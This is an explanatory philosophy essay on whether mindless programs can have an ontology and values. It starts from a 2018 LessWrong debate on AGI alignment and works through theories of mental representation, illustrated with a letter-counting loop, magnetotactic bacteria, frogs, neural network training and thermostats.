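# Can a Mindless Program Have an Ontology and Values?

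## The question and the terms it needs

An observer can ascribe to a system an ontology, which is an account of the kinds of things the system takes the world to contain, and values, which are an account of what it treats as better or worse. Whether a system with no mind can have either is a question in the philosophy of mind, and versions of it have also come up in cybernetics, decision theory and machine learning. The question matters in practice because researchers in AI alignment, who work on building AI systems that act in line with human interests, write about what those systems believe, what goals they have, and what happens to those goals when a system's picture of the world changes. If such descriptions are true only of minds, and these systems have no minds, some of that analysis may not describe anything real.

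The question's present wording comes from LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in alignment. Gordon Worley's *RFC*, a request for comments on part of a longer paper, appeared there on 5 July 2018. According to his PhilPeople profile, *G Gordon Worley III*, he founded the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute and applies phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the inside, to the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

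In the draft, Worley sorted the ways of aligning an AGI by what they act on. Developers can rewrite its algorithm, or they can measure its behaviour and push the measurements in the direction they want. He held that these are the only options if the AGI is mindless. If it has a mind, developers can also engage with its understanding of the world and keep its ontology and values in line with human interests as both change. He called such methods "philosophical" and pointed to papers by Peter de Blanc (2011) and Stuart Armstrong (2015) for what they might look like. The classification supported a larger argument about whether it is safer for alignment researchers to assume that an AGI has a mind or that it doesn't.

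In the thread under *RFC*, a commenter called cousin_it picked out the sentence with the two citations as the key to the whole post and thought it was wrong. The commenter wrote that both papers allow for AIs without minds, and knew of no alignment idea that would apply only to AIs with minds. Worley replied that neither paper is intelligible unless the reader brings minds into it, because ontology and values "exist only within the mental". In Worley's view, imagining that a mindless AI has them means treating it as a person instead of as what it is. As a counterexample, cousin_it offered a program that searches for patterns called gliders in a simulated grid. Worley responded with an even simpler program, a loop that counts letters in a file.

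Neither changed the other's mind much. cousin_it's final point about the two papers was that they use "ontology" and "values" as "suggestive words for math", much as engineers use "learning", and so are no evidence that techniques which need a mind are even possible. Worley replied that he thought such evidence existed independently of those papers, but he did not present it. He added that there was no strong evidence yet for mindless techniques either. cousin_it objected that work on mindless AI had at least taken small, solid steps, such as the concept of adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), and that work on minded AI had nothing comparable.

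### The terms

Philosophers usually use "ontology" to mean an account of what exists. A system's *ontology* is, more narrowly, the kinds of things and states it uses to model its world. A chess program's ontology consists of sixty-four squares, six kinds of piece in two colours, and a few facts such as whose move it is. It doesn't include the players, the table or the tournament. A system's *axiology*, or values, is what it treats as better or worse. The chess program's axiology might be a scoring rule that counts a queen as nine points and a pawn as one.

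Ontology and values both depend on *representation*, an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it. When a car's navigation unit loses its signal in a tunnel, it may store a position two hundred metres behind the car. That stored position is a representation because it can be wrong about where the car is. Smoke accompanies fire but does not represent it in this sense, because smoke cannot be wrong about fire.

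*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, as a belief may be about the weather. The term has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. Philosophers call intentionality *derived* when it comes from a thing's users or designers. The word "rain" on a page, for example, is about rain because readers of English take it that way. They call intentionality *original* when a thing has it by itself, and the usual example is a person's expectation that it will rain. People who agree on every detail of the navigation unit's wiring can still disagree about whether its stored position is about the car by itself or only because engineers built the unit for drivers to read.

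A system is *goal-directed* if it behaves so as to bring about a certain outcome across varied circumstances. A homing missile still reaches the aircraft if the aircraft swerves, whereas a dropped stone reaches the floor only if nothing is in the way. *Valuing* is whatever must be added to goal-directedness for an outcome to matter to the system. There is no agreed account of what that addition is, or whether there is one. A missile that misses has failed by its makers' standard, but it is much less clear that anything has gone badly for the missile.

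### Two senses of "mindless"

A mindless system has no mental states of its own. The definition includes "of its own" because another commenter in the same thread, avturchin, suggested that an AI without a mind might become partly mental by building a full model of a human mind. Perhaps it would, but having a model of someone else's mind does not by itself settle whether the AI has mental states of its own.

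The larger difficulty is that "mental" can refer to subjective experience or to intentionality, the property of being about something, and Worley's draft drew on both. It began from subjective experience, and at one point likened mindless AGIs to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. In the thread, though, Worley explained that by having a mind he meant being the subject of intentional phenomena. It seems possible to have either property without the other. Somebody in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, which looks like intentionality without experience, and a vague low mood may be an experience of nothing in particular. Phenomenologists hold that experience is always experience of something, so for Worley consciousness and intentionality are closely linked. His wording changed nonetheless. Three weeks after the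 exchange, *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (Worley, 2018) still used "mindful" for an AGI with a mind. The August 2019 revision used "conscious" instead, but kept the claim about ontology and axiology.

If "mindless" means lacking consciousness, a system that feels nothing could still have an ontology, because the definition of representation doesn't mention experience. The main question is then whether such a system could have values. *On the moral patiency of non sentient beings part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a being can have goals and make choices without subjective experience. Someone who thinks outcomes can matter only to a creature that feels will accept that such a being has goals but deny that it has values.

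Consciousness, in the sense that a zombie lacks it, may make no difference to alignment. Michaël Trazzi pointed out in the thread that a zombie is by definition indistinguishable from its minded twin, so a method that works on the twin should also work on the zombie. Worley replied that he had meant something weaker, a system that matches a minded one on some set of observations but may later diverge from it. That is reasonable, but such a system is no longer a zombie by Trazzi's definition. It differs from the minded system in how it functions, and engineers can look for that difference without first settling what consciousness is.

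If "mindless" means lacking intentionality, the definition may already settle the answer, because a system whose states are not about anything represents nothing and so has no ontology. A question remains only if the system lacks *original* intentionality but may still have derived intentionality. A paper map, for example, has an ontology of roads, rivers and towns that derives entirely from the people who draw and read maps. If a program is like the map, one can still ask whether a derived ontology is good enough for someone who wants to predict or correct the program. One can also ask whether the program really is like the map, since a program, unlike a map, acts on its own states.

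### Three readings of "the program has values"

Much of the 2018 exchange turns on what kind of claim "the program has values" is supposed to be. It has at least three readings:

1. "Values" is a label for part of the program's mathematics.
2. The claim is an interpretation, and a good one if it predicts what the program does.
3. The claim states a fact about the program that holds whoever looks, and would hold if nobody did.

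Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical reward, supplies a clean case of the label. The "value" of a state s is the total reward that the program can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ is the reward on the step after that, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fourth step counts for 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29, so a program that picks the higher value will pass up an immediate reward of 5 to get it. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, an essay from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, describes the same trade-off. It says that a successful reward function lets agents "know" (the essay's quotation marks) when to give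 up immediate rewards for a larger total. On the label reading, the program only compares 7.29 with 5, which involves no knowing. Anyone with the code can check that the program makes this comparison, and renaming the quantity "score" would not change it.

The predictive reading doesn't require access to the program's code. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional systems" for things whose behaviour people can explain or predict by ascribing mental states to them. Dennett calls this practice the *intentional stance*. A club player who has never seen the chess program's code expects it to move its queen out of danger, and is usually right. On this reading, a claim that a program has mental states is more or less correct depending on how well it predicts the program's behaviour, and two incompatible interpretations may predict it equally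 well.

On the observer-independent reading, a program's values are like a stone's mass, which the stone has whether or not anyone weighs it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* also reports a common view among philosophers that agency is the capacity for intentional action, which is action caused by an agent's mental states, such as beliefs and intentions. Those states cause action whether or not anyone interprets them. Anyone who ascribes values in this sense is therefore claiming that something inside the program causes its actions and is a value in its own right.

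The readings can give different answers about the same machine. Decision theorists describe a rational agent with a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The agent takes the action a for which the sum of P(o | a) × u(o) over all outcomes o is greatest, where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Suppose a hospital robot that delivers medicines counts arrival as 1 and failure as 0. It arrives on 90% of trips by the lift and 60% by the ramp, so the sums are 0.9 and 0.6, and it takes the lift. A second robot has no numbers in it, only the rule "go to the lift, ride it, deliver". On an ordinary day the two do the same thing, and a nurse may say of either that it wants to get to the ward. As a label, "utility" fits only the robot that calculates. The observer-independent reading is harder to settle. The number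 1 does help to cause what the calculating robot does, but whether that number is *about* arrival, independently of the engineer who typed it in, is again the problem of original intentionality.

cousin_it was defending the label, with a little of the predictive reading mixed in, and Worley was denying the observer-independent fact. Those positions are compatible. Worley even allowed that his letter-counting loop has an ontology "in some very weak sense", and a purpose as people would describe it, though no purpose to itself. He also mentioned that he is a panpsychist, someone who holds that mind in some form is everywhere. So he did not think that such programs have nothing of their own, only that what they have need not be what people read into them.

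That leaves the predictive reading in dispute. Worley thought it a mistake to analyse mindless systems through such interpretations, because they reflect how people believe a system works, which may correlate with how it does work but still differ from it. The cheap robot is an example. A nurse who thinks it wants to reach the ward will expect it to try the ramp when the lift breaks down, but it will stand at the lift door. The nurse will then learn that the interpretation was wrong. An interpretation that can be refuted in this way is more than a projection, and Worley's objection is strongest against interpretations that nobody has tested in this way.

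### Four questions for any system

How useful it is to attribute an ontology or values to a system depends on the system, so we have to argue each case separately. We can use four questions to identify what is at issue in each case, and the hospital robots illustrate how to apply these questions.

1. *What does it represent?* The calculating robot stores an estimate that the lift works nine times in ten. If the lift gets worse, the estimate is wrong, so there is something in the robot that can be in error. The cheap robot has no such estimate, though it may still keep a record of which floor it is on.
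2. *What does it pursue?* The way to find out is to vary the circumstances. If a robot turns to the ramp when the lift is out, and to another corridor when a trolley blocks the ramp, then arrival is a better candidate for its goal than riding the lift.
3. *What does the observer supply?* The robot's memory holds a 1 and a 0, and it was an engineer who decided that they stood for arrival and failure. It matters here whether a rival interpretation would fit as well (*underdetermination*), and whether the interpretation is so loose that any object at all would satisfy it, which is the complaint of a *triviality argument*.
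4. *What does the attribution let anyone predict or change?* "It wants to reach the ward" may predict both robots on most days. Only in the calculating robot can an engineer raise the utility of some other outcome, say returning to the charger, and expect the behaviour to follow. In the cheap one there is no such number to raise, and the engineer has to rewrite the rule.

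## When a letter-counting loop or a bacterium represents something

The program that Worley offered in reply to cousin_it reads a file one character at a time until the file ends, adding one to a counter called acount whenever the character is an "a". Worley accepted that the counter is causally linked to the file, since each "a" increases the number. But Worley described taking that number to be how many a's the file contains as "an interpretation we can make but the program itself cannot".

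Nobody in the thread thought the loop understands its file. Worley's more interesting claim is that nothing about the loop makes its number a count of a's rather than of something else. Changing how the file stores its text is a good test of this.

### One byte, two characters

A computer stores text as numbers, and an encoding is the table that pairs those numbers with characters. In ASCII, the basis of most modern text, the letter "a" is 97, or 0x61 in hexadecimal. EBCDIC, the family of encodings native to IBM's mainframes, uses 0x81 for "a" and 0x61 for the slash, "/". When a compiler for an ASCII machine translates Worley's loop into machine code, it replaces the letter with 0x61, so the finished program only compares bytes with that number.

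Suppose the file holds the text "data/raw". The two encodings store it like this, in hexadecimal:

| Character | d | a | t | a | / | r | a | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 64 | 61 | 74 | 61 | 2F | 72 | 61 | 77 |
| EBCDIC | 84 | 81 | A3 | 81 | 61 | 99 | 81 | A6 |

On the ASCII file the loop ends with a count of 3, one for each "a". On the EBCDIC file, which has three a's and one slash, it ends with 1, which is wrong as a count of a's but right as a count of slashes. The programmer will call the 1 a mistake, but an archivist who wants to know how many folders deep the mainframe's files lie could use the same program for years without complaint. The same machine code goes through the same steps for both people, so nothing inside the loop determines whether it is counting a's or slashes. A correct answer wouldn't settle this either, because the text "and/or" contains one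 "a" and one slash and gives a count of 1 in both encodings.

One could instead say that the loop counts bytes equal to 0x61, which is true for both files, but then no file can make the loop wrong. A failed memory chip might still make the count wrong, but to say the chip "failed" is already to say that it fell short of what its makers intended.

Philosophers call this the problem of misrepresentation. If a state stands for something and can be wrong about it, some fact has to determine what it stands for. Otherwise, there is no difference between being wrong about a's and being right about slashes. The problem also arises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue addressed to researchers in that field, one speaker complains that most of the field's work doesn't deal with it. The philosopher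 John Searle held that even computation is relative to an observer, which would make "comparing bytes" an interpretation too. But even if we take the loop's computation as given, what it represents is still a puzzle.

Naturalistic theories of representation look for the deciding fact among ordinary physical ones. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw five conditions from these theories and argue that large language models, the networks behind chat programs, meet all of them. Worley's loop does much less well:

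| Condition | Does the loop meet it? |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Yes. The counter depends on the file. |
| Those states cause the system's behaviour | Barely. Each value of the counter leads to the next, and the loop does nothing else with it. |
| The states interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | No. |
| The structure of the states mirrors the structure of what they represent | In one respect. A higher number goes with more matches. |
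| A process of selection produced them | No. A programmer wrote the loop. |

Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a system may meet such conditions to a degree, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them. That seems right, and it fits Worley's remark that the loop has an ontology in a very weak sense. But it could still be unclear *what* a system represents, even if it meets several of the conditions well.

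### Covariation and the disjunction problem

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this fails. Someone sees crumpled paper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. Because paper caused the "cat" thought, the theory implies that such thoughts mean "cat or crumpled paper", which makes this one true even though the person was mistaken. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this objection, called it the *disjunction problem*. It also arises when nobody makes an error. If talk of a friend's childhood dog reminds someone of a childhood cat, the theory implies that the thought of the cat is partly about talk of dogs.

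The loop's disjunction has no natural end. An increment means "an *a* in an ASCII file, or a slash in an EBCDIC file, or a pixel of brightness 97 in a photograph", and so on through every format that uses bytes, so the count is never wrong.

Fred Dretske began with a stricter relation, which he called *indication*. A state indicates a condition if, under certain background circumstances, the probability of the condition given the state is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates a visitor. Similarly, each increment of the loop indicates an "a" in an office where every file is ASCII, but stops doing so when the first mainframe file arrives. However, a state cannot indicate something false, so indication alone cannot explain misrepresentation.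 Dretske concluded that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it. The next question is where functions come from.

Fodor tried to account for representation without functions. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, he proposed that some causes depend on others. A cleverly painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras. This doesn't show that the loop represents the letter "a". The loop reacts to both the slash and the letter because of the byte 0x61, and neither reaction depends on the other unless one counts the programmer's reason for choosing that byte. In that case, the programmer is again determining what the loop represents.

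Agreement between systems doesn't establish what they represent either. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss evidence that large models come to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, which some researchers take as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that such measurements cannot explain why an internal state has one content and not another. The letter-counting loop supports their point, since a thousand copies of it would agree on every file, and this would be no evidence that they count letters.

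Theories that rely on what a state regularly tracks also have difficulty with errors that happen every time. Suppose an office has run the loop only on EBCDIC files, and its clerks have always read the output as the number of a's. It is natural to say that the loop has been wrong since it was installed, even though it has tracked slashes all along. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) raises the possibility that nothing is really coloured and that our experiences of colour misrepresent objects in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have difficulty allowing for this, and counts it as a major consideration against them.

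### Resemblance and use

A map represents a region partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Structural theories extend this idea to internal states. Relations among the states must preserve relations among the things they represent, even if the relations are of different kinds. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the best-known example, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations have strong excitatory connections. In several models of route planning, the network can run "offline", while the rat stays put, and use those connections to find a short path to a goal.

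Resemblance is too common to be enough for representation. The order of the loop's counter values matches the order of the running totals of a's in an ASCII file, but it matches the totals of slashes equally well in an EBCDIC file, where the same byte encodes a slash. In an example from Williams, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids.

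Structural theorists therefore require that the system exploit the resemblance, a requirement Williams divides into two tests. First, later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. Second, the system's success at its task must depend on how well those relations match the outside ones. Worley's loop fails the first test because nothing in it reads the counter. If a second program sorted files by their counts, the combined system would pass it, because the order of the counts would affect what happens next. Whether the combined system passed the second test would depend on whether its task was to sort by letters or by slashes. So the structural theory also needs an account of what a system is supposed to do, and that account can't come from resemblance.

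### Selection and the magnetic bacterium

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect. Teleological theories usually explain the difference by history. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, and the noise did not help. On this account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that led selection to preserve the kind. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, so it can *malfunction*.

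*Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to representation. Roughly, what a state represents depends on what it, or the system that uses it, was selected to do. The state misrepresents when it occurs without the condition that its function requires. This standard is purely descriptive. We can conclude from a heart's history that it has malfunctioned, but not that anyone ought to do anything about it.

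Dretske's example was a bacterium. Certain aquatic bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnetic crystals that align the cell with the Earth's field like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the field lines slope down towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north along them heads for the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* describes. The mud contains little oxygen, and oxygen is toxic to the kind of bacterium Dretske had in mind. If a bar magnet is held nearby in the right position, the cell swims up towards the surface and dies.

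In a simplified version of the history, the cells in some ancestral population differed in which way their magnets steered them. Cells that swam down reached water where they could live and divide, and cells that swam up mostly died. Today's cells have their magnets because magnets like these guided earlier cells to water low in oxygen. When the bar magnet draws a cell upward, the cell's own magnets fail to do what explains why such cells have them. This would be true even if no biologist had ever studied the cells.

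The bacterium is about as mindless as a living thing can be, and nobody designed its magnets or reads them. Yet its evolutionary history sets a standard by which its steering can go wrong. In the 2018 exchange, Worley was right that the loop has no such standard of its own, since it can miscount only by the standard of a programmer or a user. But the loop lacks its own standard because of how it came to exist, so its case doesn't show that every mindless system depends on an interpreter in the same way.

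Such claims are about history and biology, so they can also be false. *The identification and interpretation of fossil magnetotactic bacteria* (2008) reports that many magnetotactic bacteria grow best under narrow chemical conditions, often in the zone where oxygenated water gives way to oxygen-free water. Philosophers tend to write that the magnets lead the bacteria to oxygen-free mud. For those species "oxygen-free mud" is probably the wrong content, since the deepest mud would be too far down, and fieldwork can correct an observer who attributes it.

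Teleosemantics takes for granted that a system is already organised to use its states. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that the theory explains the content of those states but not how that organisation arose. The bacterium uses a magnetic direction by swimming along it. Without something that used the direction, selection would have had nothing to favour. The loop has nothing that uses its counter, which goes up and then sits in memory.

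### North, down or low oxygen

Dretske saw a difficulty in his own example. The magnets plausibly have the function of indicating low oxygen, but it is just as plausible that their function is to indicate magnetic north, since they led cells to low oxygen by pointing north. Their function could also be to indicate which way is down. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they do it perfectly even beside a bar magnet, and the cell dies without having made any error.

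Dretske's first remedy was to require learning. If a creature can always learn new ways to detect a thing, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the creature dies. The requirement also implied that innate states have no content, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having content at all.

Ruth Millikan answered by looking at the *consumer* of a state, the system that uses it. In the bacterium, the mechanisms that move the cell did their job in the past only when the magnet pointed towards less oxygen, whether or not it also pointed north. The content is therefore low oxygen, and a cell beside a bar magnet misrepresents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the emphasis on consumers is what settles the content, because one can also describe a consumer's function in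 terms of either oxygen or north. Millikan narrows the content by further asking what had to be true of the world for the use of the state to succeed.

"It follows magnetic north" is a good prediction about a single bacterium from the northern hemisphere, and an experimenter can use it to work out what the cell will do near a magnet. "It leads to low oxygen" is a better prediction about populations. In the southern hemisphere the field lines slope upward towards the north, so a north-seeking cell would swim towards the surface, where there is usually more oxygen. Selection for pointing north for its own sake would still produce northward swimmers there, whereas selection for reaching low oxygen would produce cells that swim south, which is what biologists usually find. This comparison doesn't separate "low oxygen" from "down". Testing that would require a population living where the oxygen-poor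 water is on top.

The standard example in this literature is the frog, which flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that experimenters throw. A frog that swallows a pellet may be misrepresenting it as a fly or correctly representing it as a small, dark, moving thing. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which, because if all the small dark things around ancestral frogs were flies, snapping at flies was exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things.

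The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, not just on what occurs together. The heart's pumping and thumping always occurred together, but only pumping kept animals alive, so making noise isn't the heart's function. This reply doesn't settle what the frog represents, because both properties were causally relevant. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander gave a parallel from physiology. A gene might change the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which lets the antelope take up more oxygen and so live on higher ground, where it finds better pasture. Selection would favour the gene for all of these effects at once.

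Millikan and Neander resolve the frog's case in opposite ways:

- On Millikan's theory the state means "frog food". The frog's prey-catching system fed ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. The pellet is an error.
- On Neander's theory the state means something like "small, dark and moving". A state represents the things that selection shaped the system to *respond to*, and a frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value. The pellet is no error. Frogs with a damaged thalamus (a relay centre in the brain) will snap at an experimenter's hand or at their own limbs, and those snaps are errors.

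Neander needs another rule to avoid the conclusion that the content is only a pattern of light on the retina. If selection favoured responding to one link in a causal chain as a means of responding to another, the content is that other link. The eye responds to light as a means of responding to the moving thing, so the content is the moving thing. Applied to the bacterium, the rule implies that the magnets respond to the local field as a means of responding to the Earth's field. The bar magnet would then cause an error after all, but an error about north, since the magnets do not react to oxygen. Applying the rule here is an extrapolation, because Neander's account covers only low-level, non-conceptual cognition, as Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, and a bacterium may have no cognition.

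Millikan's approach has an awkward case of its own. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. The kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill each morning to see something red at the top. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state means "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf right in front of it and would walk up to a red flag planted among them. Millikan accepts this result, but many readers will not. I think the critics do better on the test of prediction that the hospital robots passed, because we can predict where a kimu will go next from where the red things are.

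*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions to the frog's case is convincing. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in the indeterminacy, and David Papineau accepts it for creatures whose beliefs and desires are not separate states. Selection still narrows the candidates considerably. For the frog, they are a few links in one causal chain, whereas anything that sets off the loop could equally be what it counts. But the theory was meant to explain whether the frog was mistaken about the pellet, and the answer depends on which link is chosen.

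### A duplicate with no history

Teleosemantics holds that a state's content comes from a history of selection or learning, so a thing without such a history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by coincidence, an exact physical copy of himself. The copy, Swampman, would talk like Davidson, and Davidson's friends would notice no difference. But no selection or learning produced Swampman's brain, so according to teleosemantics its states are about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's naturalistic colleagues, in which this case was their most important reason for not adopting teleosemantics.

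Defenders have replied that an appearance of design can mislead. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" never moves. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so there is nothing it fails to do, even though it looks broken. The reply is persuasive about the car, and would be equally persuasive about a stretch of random memory that happened to match Worley's loop byte for byte. It is less persuasive about Swampman, because many philosophers think that consciousness depends only on the present state of the body. If so, Swampman may have a sensation of red. It will then seem to him that something is red, which already looks like a state with content.

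Millikan and Neander also argue that intuitions are the wrong kind of evidence. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was not H₂O would not be water, whatever people said on first seeing it. Similarly, they argue, we should use the best theory of real creatures to decide whether Swampman has thoughts. Nicholas Shea's answer, which Landau and Keren adopt for artificial systems, departs less from intuition. He holds that Swampman has no settled content when it is created, but acquires some as it acts, gets feedback and keeps the habits that succeed.

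If we have a complete description of Swampman's body, knowing its history doesn't help us predict its behaviour, but the history matters when we judge whether some of that behaviour is a mistake.

### Training as selection

Shea's answer matters for software because it allows functions to come from learning. Other defenders of teleosemantics also allow this. Papineau appeals to learning, Dretske to conditioning, and Justin Garson to any process that retains some items and discards others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though, there is no established agreement on which processes can produce functions.

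A letter-counting loop could also arise without anyone writing it. An engineer could have a machine generate short programs at random, run each on a thousand ASCII files, and keep those whose output matches the number of a's that human readers found. If one of the survivors compares every byte with 0x61, it still exists because its output matched the number of a's. That is a reason to say it miscounts on its first EBCDIC file, even though nobody chose 0x61. But as with the frog, the selection doesn't settle whether the program represents a's or 0x61 bytes, because the two went together in every file used.

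Training a neural network is a more efficient process of this kind. The network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error on examples. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this satisfies teleosemantics. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that aid reproduction do, and the function of a configuration of weights is whatever explains its role in reducing the loss. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, while training moves weights toward lower loss. They don't think this matters, because either process supplies a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. That seems right, since a function depends on why a feature persisted, and a feature can persist for the same reason however it first arose.

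The engineer's role is harder to dismiss, but an internal state of a trained network could still have a function that its engineers never intended and haven't yet discovered. Functions can explain original intentionality only if they don't depend on anyone's intentions. Because an engineer chose the loss, a trained network's functions may be as derived as those of the handwritten loop. But the engineer chooses only what to reward. A breeder who keeps the fastest greyhounds also favours details of heart and lung that the breeder has never heard of, and those details have functions that nobody assigned to them. The content of a network's internal state could likewise depend partly on the engineer's choice of loss without being the engineer's interpretation of that state.

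This also means that the function can differ from the designer's purpose. Williams illustrates this with language models, which first go through *pre-training*, where they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears of it. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name capitals, and has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw". A company that built the model to answer questions will call the answer wrong. But pre-training compared the model's guesses only with text, so it reinforced a disposition to produce likely continuations.

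Such a model may still represent more than words. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a network might represent the world as a means of predicting the next word, much as a frog detects small dark things as a means of finding food. Whether any network does so is an empirical question. If one does, we will again have to ask which link in the chain counts as the content.

Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of responses and further training favours the kind they prefer. Williams argues that this changes the task, because the raters judge what the responses mean, and a false answer can now count against the model. But the feedback still depends on what the raters believe. If they prefer a fluent falsehood, training strengthens whatever produced it, and the falsehood counts as a success by the standard that training has set.

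## Whether a thermostat has a goal, and whether it values it

Worley's loop produces a count that nothing in the program uses. A thermostat also has a simple internal state that varies with the world, but it uses that state to switch a heater, which changes the temperature that the state depends on. This circle, which engineers call feedback, has made the thermostat a standard example in arguments about whether a machine can have a goal, and whether anything more would be needed for the goal to matter to it.

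### What the loop does

The idea is old. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes a letter-writer who said in 1624 that a furnace by Cornelis Drebbel could "maintain the fire at any degree of heat desired".

 Drebbel's furnace kept its own heat steady, and a household thermostat does the same for a room.

An old-fashioned thermostat set to 20°C contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other. The strip closes an electrical contact at 19°C, turning the heater on, and opens it at 21°C, turning the heater off. Between those temperatures the heater stays as it was, which prevents it from switching every few seconds. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes this kind of system in general terms. A comparator finds the difference between the actual state and the goal, an error signal passes that difference to a controller, and the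 goal has a range of tolerance, here 19 to 21°C.

Now suppose it is 5°C outside, and the room loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the street. With the window shut it loses 3 degrees an hour at 20°C, and the heater supplies 6. The room takes about 40 minutes to warm from 19 to 21°C and about 40 minutes to cool again. A heater on a timer, 40 minutes on and 40 minutes off, would produce the same temperatures. The difference appears when somebody opens the window:

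| Window | Loss at 20°C, degrees per hour | Thermostat's heater runs | Room with thermostat | Room with timer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 3 | half the time | 19–21°C | 20°C |
| Ajar | 4.5 | three-quarters of the time | 19–21°C | 15°C |
| Wide open | 7.5 | all the time | settles at 17°C | 11°C |

Keeping the room near 20°C is therefore a good candidate for the thermostat's goal. The timer has no such goal, even though nobody could tell the two apart on a day when the window stays shut.

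### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow, is the classic defence of goals in machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

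Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal, for them, was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They called purposeful behaviour *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the object corrects its course according to its remaining distance from the goal. Their example was a target-seeking torpedo. If it is heading to the left of a ship, signals from the ship steer it to the right, and if the ship moves, the correction changes.

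Many machines fail this test. A clock moves in an orderly way but not towards a final condition, and a gun can serve a purpose but can also fire at random. A striking snake is an intermediate case because its strike has a goal but is too fast for the snake to correct midway.

On this account, the torpedo turns because of its current error, so purpose doesn't require a future event to cause a present one. A machine that corrects its error too strongly will overshoot, receive an even stronger signal in the opposite direction, and swing wider and wider. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something similar when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

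"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions thermostats, and holding a temperature is not quite a "final condition", but a thermostat uses error to control its behavior just as a target-seeking torpedo does. A greater difficulty is that the paper defines behavior as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. The paper admits that this definition is vague, yet it also describes servomechanisms, its term for machines like the torpedo, as *intrinsically* purposeful.

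The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that even a motionless object "behaves" under the definition of behavior if the things around it move. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January has reached a definite relation in time to an event, so its breakdown would count as purposeful. Taylor also objected that a goal need not exist. Someone can spend an hour looking for a pin in a house that has none, and then there is no pin for the search to bring them into relation with, or to send them signals.

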